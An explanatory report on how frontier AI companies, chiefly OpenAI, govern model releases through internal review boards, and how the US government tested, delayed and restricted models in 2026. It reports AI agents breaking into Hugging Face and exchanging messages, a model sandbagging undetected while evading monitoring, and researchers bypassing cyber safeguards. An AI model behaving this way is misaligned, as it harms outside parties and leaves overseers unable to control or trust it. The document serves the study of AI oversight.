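# Internal review boards for frontier AI releases, and government involvement before and during development

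## What a frontier model release is and who decides on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and decide whether to release them. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, whether to chosen customers, to the public, or as files that anyone can download. The decision usually follows an internal review, in which staff test the model for dangerous abilities and a group of senior people looks at the results. The company then launches the model, delays it, or adds safeguards before launching it. Governments had little part in these decisions until recently. The United States has tested some models before release since 2024, and in June 2026 it asked OpenAI to hold back one model and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two others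 already in use.

### Basic terms

Policy writers often use "frontier model" in a narrower sense. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues applied it to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They also conceded that their definition was too loose for a regulation.

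Officials have used stand-ins instead. A 2023 US executive order used the amount of computing power that went into training, while the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. A rule based on ability takes effect later than one based on computing power, because a company knows its computing budget before training starts but not what the model will be able to do.

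An internal review board is a group inside a company that examines a model before release and either advises on the decision or makes it. Companies use different names for it. The board works from a safety framework, the company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Such a policy works mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. A company can also act before tests have established whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to the Bloomberg Government news item *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025).

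In pre-release government testing, a developer gives a public body access to an unreleased model, and that body evaluates it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under agreements with the developers.

### From training to release, and who can stop it

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment needs to be divided further into limited release, general release and publication of weights, because these differ in who can stop the model.

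During training, only the company is in a position to stop, and it sometimes does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of the work in its research clusters, including runs in which a frontier model could execute code. In September 2026, the company went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts.) In OpenAI's view, this documentation would ideally be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration, and it set these guidelines for itself.

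The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's staff and systems start using the model, often well before any release. Here too, only the company can readily stop the model's use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The company paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, then used what it had learned to write new tests. A review that began only as a launch approached would have come too late for that model. Outside rules cover this stage only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match legal requirements, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

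In a staged release, a company gives a few approved users access to the model first and widens access later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of this. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

A government can intervene at this point, at least by making a request. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first such request before a launch in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration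 lifted the limits in July after CAISI tested the model.

A government can still restrict a model after its general release, as the United States did with Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

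The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reconstructed the likely one from export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public comment. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but unsettled, because a hosted model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) never leave the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

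Customers had no say in these decisions. The shutdown frustrated cybersecurity and technology firms, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A customer can stop using a model or report a fault that prompts others to act, but it cannot block a release or prevent a withdrawal.

Nobody can recall a model once a company has published its weights, or parameters, because anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards, a danger that the 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) listed alongside "substantial benefits to innovation". The company can keep its next model closed and prosecutors can pursue misuse, but neither step removes the copies already downloaded.

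### Advice, decision and veto

Outsiders learn little from knowing that a review board exists unless they also know what it can do. An advisory group gives an opinion that the decision-maker may disregard. A group with the power to decide determines whether the model is released. The holder of a veto can block a release but cannot order one.

OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which the company announced in December 2025, is an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. The Safety and Security Committee, through which OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversees the business, can require changes or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had often asked for more data before a final review.

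That is decent evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives, but weaker evidence that it has a working veto. A request that management grants doesn't show whether the committee could have overruled a refusal.

There is a similar gap between a voluntary promise and a legal duty. A company that writes its own safety framework can rewrite it, and no regulator can fine it for doing so unless some law makes the framework binding. OpenAI separates the two in its documents. According to OpenAI (2026), the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May shows how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anyone relying on a particular safeguard needs to know which document contains it. The accord on internal controls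 and audits that companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also a voluntary promise.

The federal scheme for testing models before release is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. But the events of June make it less clear how voluntary participation is. By the government's account, as Rozenshtein relates it, officials first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or pull it, Anthropic refused, and the export order followed. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks after that order. It had no legal duty to comply, but it had just seen that refusing could lead to an export order.

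### Why a release is hard to judge

Tests can miss a model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues noted that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that new techniques can make a model more capable after its release. A clean test result therefore means that testers did not find the ability with the methods and time they had. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model, for example, emerged only in actual use.

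Safeguards are no easier to assess. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards. Within three days of the launch, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around those safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others with the report could check the claim by running the same prompts on the same models.

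The company still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. By the company's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The dispute lacked a common scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one based on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort a real attack would need and how easily others could find the technique. Without a scale like this, a review board cannot say in advance which faults should hold a model back, and a government cannot say which would justify a recall.

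Competition also rewards speed. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that accepts such delays alone gives its rivals an advantage. Governments face this pressure too. CIO Dive reported that President Trump scrapped an earlier version of the June 2026 order after industry pushback.

Competition can even change how developers measure danger. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with models already available, which is a fair way to estimate the harm that one release adds. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a level that no board would have approved in a single release.

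A company that publishes a model's weights cannot later repair every copy, so its reviewers have to judge the release correctly the first time and consider what the model will do once someone has removed its safeguards. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards after release because every request passed through systems it controlled.

### History: from the licensing proposals of 2023 to government testing in 2026

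Some in the AI industry supported government licensing of frontier models in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape into the wild, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. In his written testimony, he was more cautious, suggesting that the government consider licensing or registration. He opposed a six-month pause in development, but noted that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and deploying it.

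Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed a fuller scheme. They called industry self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough, and said governments would also need ways to set safety standards, see what developers were doing, and enforce compliance, with licences as one option. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. Their proposed minimum standards were risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules tied to the assessed risk, and continued monitoring afterwards.

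President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, sought to give the government visibility into frontier AI development. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These provisions gave the government information but no power to refuse a release. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule but never finalized it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, and President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025.

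The same administration changed direction in 2026, when officials and security experts grew alarmed at how well models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find software vulnerabilities. In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called the June order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The order addresses narrower concerns than those of 2023. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift away from AI safety, meaning keeping models aligned with human values, and toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

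Licensing returned to the debate around the same time, though the order expressly does not authorise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein judged that the letter offered no such protection, and that Congress would have to set standards and a defined process if the government meant to keep switching models on and off.

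## How to set up an internal review board: members, powers and independence

A company that sets up an internal review board has to settle who sits on it, who appoints and removes the members, whether the board advises or decides, who can overrule it, what information it is entitled to, and whether it also covers internal deployment. OpenAI's arrangement is a good starting point because the company has written down most of the steps and a serious incident tested them in 2026.

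### How OpenAI divides the decision

Review at OpenAI starts with the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior staff from different parts of the company. OpenAI set up the group in December 2023, along with the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group receives reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment.

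The recommendation goes to the chief executive or their designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Management can also decide without waiting for the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The group does have the final say on two preliminary questions. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power matters because a model outside the framework never reaches a review.

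The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can examine decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, overseen by a nonprofit, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires committee members to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

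The committee can halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. So in practice, a model goes out if management wants to release it and the committee does not object. The Safety Advisory Group can influence management and the committee but cannot itself stop a release.

### What changed in 2026

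OpenAI revised its safety rules several times in 2026, but this chain for releases appears to remain in place. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said at the time "remains the foundation" of its approach, for details of deployment governance. The new framework added some oversight. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes, and the Safety and Security Committee receives any material change to the new framework.

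However, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the May framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the May framework, but it is less clear that a state could enforce duties that appear only in the older one.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and it had found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not specify them. In September, OpenAI was still using that version.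 It had paused some work on Astra and was putting safeguards in place, but had not published the standard they had to meet. A review board in that position has to judge its hardest case without a rule agreed in advance.

The September training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, went further. Under the procedure 卜 described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the training team prepares a safety case for a run. Someone from another team then looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

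OpenAI said it was still putting these guidelines into practice. If it follows them as written, its head of safety will be able to stop a training run alone, but the Safety Advisory Group still won't be able to stop a release. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the group. A veto over training does not meet that demand, but it adds a check at a stage where OpenAI's written procedures had been weak.

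### How other companies divide it

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company frameworks by the independent evaluator METR, identifies arrangements for internal or external oversight as one of their shared features. The companies' 2025 frameworks gave the final decision to quite different people. Companies revise these documents often, so they are a better guide to the range of designs than to present practice.

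Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Requiring the officer's approval gives a safety official a formal part in the decision, which OpenAI's framework does not, but the officer is still a company executive.

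Google DeepMind came closer to having a board that decides. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that might do this but didn't list their members. An outsider could therefore tell that the release needed approval, but not how independent the approvers were.

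Microsoft and Meta kept the decision with management. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, approved deployment based on a written recommendation. At Meta, a leadership team decided after researchers, product staff and other reviewers had assessed the remaining risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework did not set up a review board, but it provided for employees responsible for particular risks, called "risk owners".

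These powers depend on how strong the company's policy is. The Future of Life Institute criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy, issued in 2026, for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. If a company drops such a commitment, its reviewers can still argue for a pause, but they can no longer cite a rule that requires one.

The table sets OpenAI's choices beside the main alternatives.

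| Design choice | OpenAI's arrangement | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Senior staff from several departments | A mix of staff and outside experts |
| Who appoints and removes members | Management appoints members and the chair for one-year terms | A board committee appoints them and must agree to any removal |
| Advice or decision | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides | No release without the board's approval |
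| Who can overrule it | Management, in either direction; the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release | Only a body with no responsibility for sales |
| What it is entitled to know | Test and safeguard reports, plus further tests on request | The same, plus automatic notice of incidents and direct access to staff |
| Internal deployment | Covered for significant new agents and critical models | Review before any new frontier model gets broad internal access |

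### Who should sit on the board

Insiders know the model well and can meet at short notice, but they share the company's assumptions. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A board drawn from the same experts would probably have made the same mistake.

The chief scientist is also one of three leaders who can each veto a training run under the September guidelines, along with a senior research manager and the head of safety. The head of safety can block a run without the other two's agreement. But the chief scientist and the research manager help run the research they would be judging, so the three vetoes offer less protection than three independent ones would.

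Outsiders are more detached from the company but have less time to oversee it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. A part-time director without staff has to rely on management's summary of the evidence, often shortly before a launch. Outsiders also need to be checked for conflicts of interest. OpenAI recently appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. Each runs a business that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

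The Safety Advisory Group can ask independent experts to comment on the evidence, but it is not required to. Requiring it to consult them when a model is near a threshold would bring in outside knowledge without giving outsiders the decision. A dissent report would also require little extra work. It assigns someone to argue against the model, so that objections do not depend on a colleague volunteering to raise them. There is no obvious reason to limit it to training runs.

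A board also needs someone to be accountable for the tests it relies on. In August 2026, Goryachev (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Senior staff in several other teams took over the work. Testers who work more closely with researchers may notice problems sooner. But if no single team is responsible for the results, a review board may struggle to find out who accepted a gap in the testing.

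### Who appoints and removes the members

OpenAI's management appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair. Members serve for a year, after which management may reappoint them. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, and management expects to rotate that role too. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

Short renewable terms also make members dependent on management, because anyone who wants another year needs the goodwill of the executives whose launch they may have to oppose. The framework has no rule on removing a member before the term ends. Longer terms that management cannot renew would reduce this pressure, as would letting the Safety and Security Committee appoint members. But chief executives may ignore advisers they did not choose and turn to an informal circle instead. Requiring the committee's consent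 only for removals would be a reasonable compromise, because management could still pick people it trusts but could not drop them on its own for giving unwelcome advice.

OpenAI's first board-level Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Fortune (2024) noted that this could draw scrutiny. That September, OpenAI announced an independent oversight committee, chaired by Kolter, that excluded Altman and had the power to delay launches.

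The committee is now formally separate from the company, but the people are largely the same. Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out a condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. By September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named the second such director.

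Because of the overlap, the same director may have to ignore revenue when deciding whether to halt a model and then deal with the lost revenue at the company's board meeting. The rule that only the mission counts gives directors a good legal answer to investors who complain. But it cannot guarantee that commercial worries had no influence, because nobody can observe a director's motives.

### Whether it advises or decides, and who can overrule it

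One argument for an advisory board is accountability, since a chief executive who makes the final decision cannot blame a committee when it goes wrong. Another is that advisers may speak more bluntly when they do not have to bear the commercial cost of a delay. OpenAI's rule against "filibustering" addresses the worry that a divided or slow group could block a launch by failing to reach a view.

But an advisory board fails in the most important case, when management badly wants to launch and the reviewers think it should not. A board with the power to decide, or at least a veto, still has some control over management in that case. However, its members may come under the pressure that executives now face and start to find reasons to approve. Members who hold a veto therefore need stronger protection than members who only advise. OpenAI's September guidelines give three executives a veto, but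 all three work under the chief executive.

As a middle course, a company could leave the decision with its chief executive but forbid any release until the review board has given a written opinion, with a deadline to prevent stalling. Management could still reject the opinion, but it would be on file. OpenAI's current rule allows management to proceed without its review group's participation, so even this modest requirement would be a change.

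It makes sense to let a senior body freely overrule reviewers to hold a model back, but to make it difficult to overrule them to release one. Holding a model back usually results in delay, while releasing it may do harm that the company cannot reverse, especially if it has published the weights. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits this principle because it can stop a release but has no need to order one. Management's power over the Safety Advisory Group does not, because management can reject a cautious recommendation as easily as a permissive one.

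OpenAI's framework lets the committee review management's decisions, but does not require anyone to tell the committee each time management rejects the advisory group's advice. Such a requirement would be a small burden. Management would have to explain its reasons to directors before the launch, and the committee could concentrate on the few releases where reviewers and executives disagreed.

Some decisions can be automated so that they do not have to wait for a board meeting. Under the September guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The pause then does not depend on whether a junior employee feels able to interrupt an expensive run. Such rules work only for dangers that the company has foreseen and built an alert for, so they can support a review board but not replace it.

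### What it is entitled to know

On paper, both of OpenAI's review bodies have good access to information. The Safety Advisory Group receives the test results and can commission deeper studies, and the Safety and Security Committee can require reports from management. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is too sensitive.

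The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in this arrangement. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but nobody understood what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures.

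The committee's right to demand reports would have been of little use if directors had never heard of the event, because they could not have asked about it. A review board therefore needs a list of events that staff must report without being asked. A frontier developer's list would plausibly include any escape from a test environment and any discovery that monitoring was switched off. The threshold has to be low enough to catch events whose importance is unclear at the time, as it was in May, so the board will read some reports that turn out not to matter.

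Information also has to reach the board by routes that management does not control. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They disputed what they understood to be the reasons for their dismissal and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

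The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and does not show that the dismissals were unjustified. Its point about information holds either way, because staff who are unsure what they may say will tell the board less, whatever its formal rights. A board can guard against this by meeting researchers without their managers present, and by requiring the company to notify it before dismissing anyone who has recently given it evidence.

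### Whether it also covers internal deployment

The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and under evaluation, so a board that looks only at releases would have missed them. Internal users may also have more access to a model than any customer does, and the model may have more access to the company's systems.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly allows for this. It covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with "high" cyber capability. Safeguards for "critical" models must start during development. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI listed alignment tests and close monitoring of a model's behaviour as its measures for internal deployment.

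The usual objection to board review is that a frontier company produces many versions of a model, and fully reviewing each would slow research and overwhelm the reviewers. A sensible trigger for review would therefore depend on what changes. A modest update to a chatbot that staff use for drafting hardly needs board review, but a new agent with access to research code and credentials does.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research proposed a separate structure for internal deployment. An Internal Deployment Team of technical staff would monitor how the company uses its own systems. It would report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would have a broader membership and authority over that use. A single approval is not enough because internal use is continuous, and the engineers watching the logs may not be the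 right people to decide how much risk the company should take.

A separate board divides responsibility for a single model. The internal board might accept a weakness because only staff can reach the model, and the release board might later assume that someone had fixed it. The two boards would therefore need a shared record of unresolved problems. The internal board's name also suggests that its work starts later than it should. The Hugging Face attack took place during testing, before what most companies would call deployment, so the board would have to start overseeing a model when the model first gets tools or a network connection.

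A small company is probably better off with one board that has a wider remit. A company running thousands of agents on its own research has a stronger case for two boards, because supervising the agents every day would leave a release board little time for anything else.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The clearest test of a board's independence at an AI company came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had all the legal power they needed, because the nonprofit controlled the company and no investor could outvote them.

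Their decision lasted less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

People still dispute why the staff took his side. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI attributed their support to the company's mission, while former employees pointed to money and internal distrust, according to an automatically generated summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Staff did have money at stake, since the company was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued it at roughly $86 billion. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from a petition signed during a crisis how much each mattered.

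The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board, but its investigation did not settle the underlying complaints either. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required removal. Tech Brew later reported that the investigation had produced no written report and that allies of Altman now filled the board. Without a full report, outsiders cannot judge whether the original directors were right.

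The case is imperfect evidence about release reviews, since OpenAI's summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and denied that product safety had caused it. Still, the directors lost because they could not win the support of the people the company depended on and explained very little to the public and their own staff. A review board that blocks an important launch could face the same anger from employees, investors and customers.

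A narrow power may be more useful to a board than a sweeping one. Dismissing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, so directors will rarely try it and may fail if they do. Asking for a two-week delay is a much smaller step, and Kolter's committee has done that at least twice without a public fight.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models for major risks before public use. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo said this version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4.

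Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's model, but then confirmed that small Bing tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of Bing's strange behaviour, but this claim rests on his account.

OpenAI's directors apparently didn't know about the missed review at first. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in *The Wall Street Journal*, an employee stopped a director in a hallway and mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of them.

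The members' independence made no difference in India because the model reached users before the board could review it. Microsoft already had a copy, and no technical control stopped it from running a test. A company can prevent this by designing its software not to serve a model to outside users without a recorded approval. The same requirement has to bind any partner that holds the weights, and it has to cover small trials, since Microsoft's engineers may not have considered a limited test a release.

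## How an internal release review runs, from first test to decision

An internal release review gathers evidence about a model and ends in a decision to release it, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out most of the steps. In 2026 OpenAI applied it to GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber capability. As an invented example, suppose a company has built a coding agent called Heron and wants to sell it to the public.

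### What triggers a review

OpenAI reviews any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on its safeguards already covers the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and major changes to a model already in use, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). A smaller model derived from a reviewed one usually needs no new safeguards unless it seems to have become much more capable.

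In November 2026, OpenAI described two reviews that a model and its safeguards must pass, one before the model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the model works in an environment cut off from the internet. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so its mistakes can affect the company's own systems straight away.

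Before its staff use a new model, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around safety restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It also replays records of work done with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before release, it runs more safety tests and automated attacks, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use. 日本時事新聞 reported that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, which suggests that it does not check every decision.

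This step fails when a team treats a major change as a routine update. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on always-on agents, which it calls "dots", to the system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-6 Astra. A model that works around the clock has more chances to do damage, but a product team could easily see the agents as just another feature because OpenAI had already reviewed the model they run on. A company can look for missed reviews by comparing everything that users or staff can reach with its list of finished reviews. Any launch missing from the list is a warning sign, even if it caused no harm.

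### Testing what the model can do

Testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI's testers use the model's most capable settings, the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers may also need to fine-tune the model, because outsiders will be able to do the same.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model under review. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

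A test score can be misleadingly high if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. If Astra had merely memorised the answers, its score should have dropped sharply on the new test. It still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

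Scores can also be too low. The testers may lack good tools, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, which pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without being caught. One sign that a score is too low is a big jump after a small change to the prompt or tools. Another is that the model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind.

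Heron's testers give it 200 hacking tasks, and it solves 104 of them, or 52%.

### Comparing the results with a threshold

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A review board therefore needs to add a margin for abilities the tests failed to bring out.

Heron's company has set its threshold for this test at 60%. The company's last three models gained 5, 8 and 12 points on the same test in the six months after release, as users built better tools. The board uses the largest gain as its margin, so Heron's adjusted score is 52 + 12 = 64%. Because this is above the threshold, the board treats Heron as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. With 200 tasks, the measured score could also easily be seven points too high or too low by chance.

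The board should fix the margin before testing starts and record the date, because people who have seen the score may be tempted to choose a margin that gives the result they want. A margin of seven points would have put Heron at 59%, just under the line, and someone could have found a way to justify it. If the margin changes after the results arrive, somebody outside the product team should ask why.

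Thresholds also leave room for judgement because companies define them in words. OpenAI's "critical" cyber threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. No test score corresponds exactly to that ability, so OpenAI's reviewers weigh all the evidence, including how reliable each test is. This is sensible, but it also lets them explain away worrying results. A board that often discounts high scores but never questions low ones is probably biased towards release.

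In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out a critical rating for Astra, and it stepped up its testing of safeguards. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. By acting before the rating was confirmed, the company could start work on protections several weeks earlier.

### Testing the safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm and match each to a safeguard. They then choose how to measure each safeguard and how well it has to work. They consider malicious users separately from a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, because the two dangers need different safeguards.

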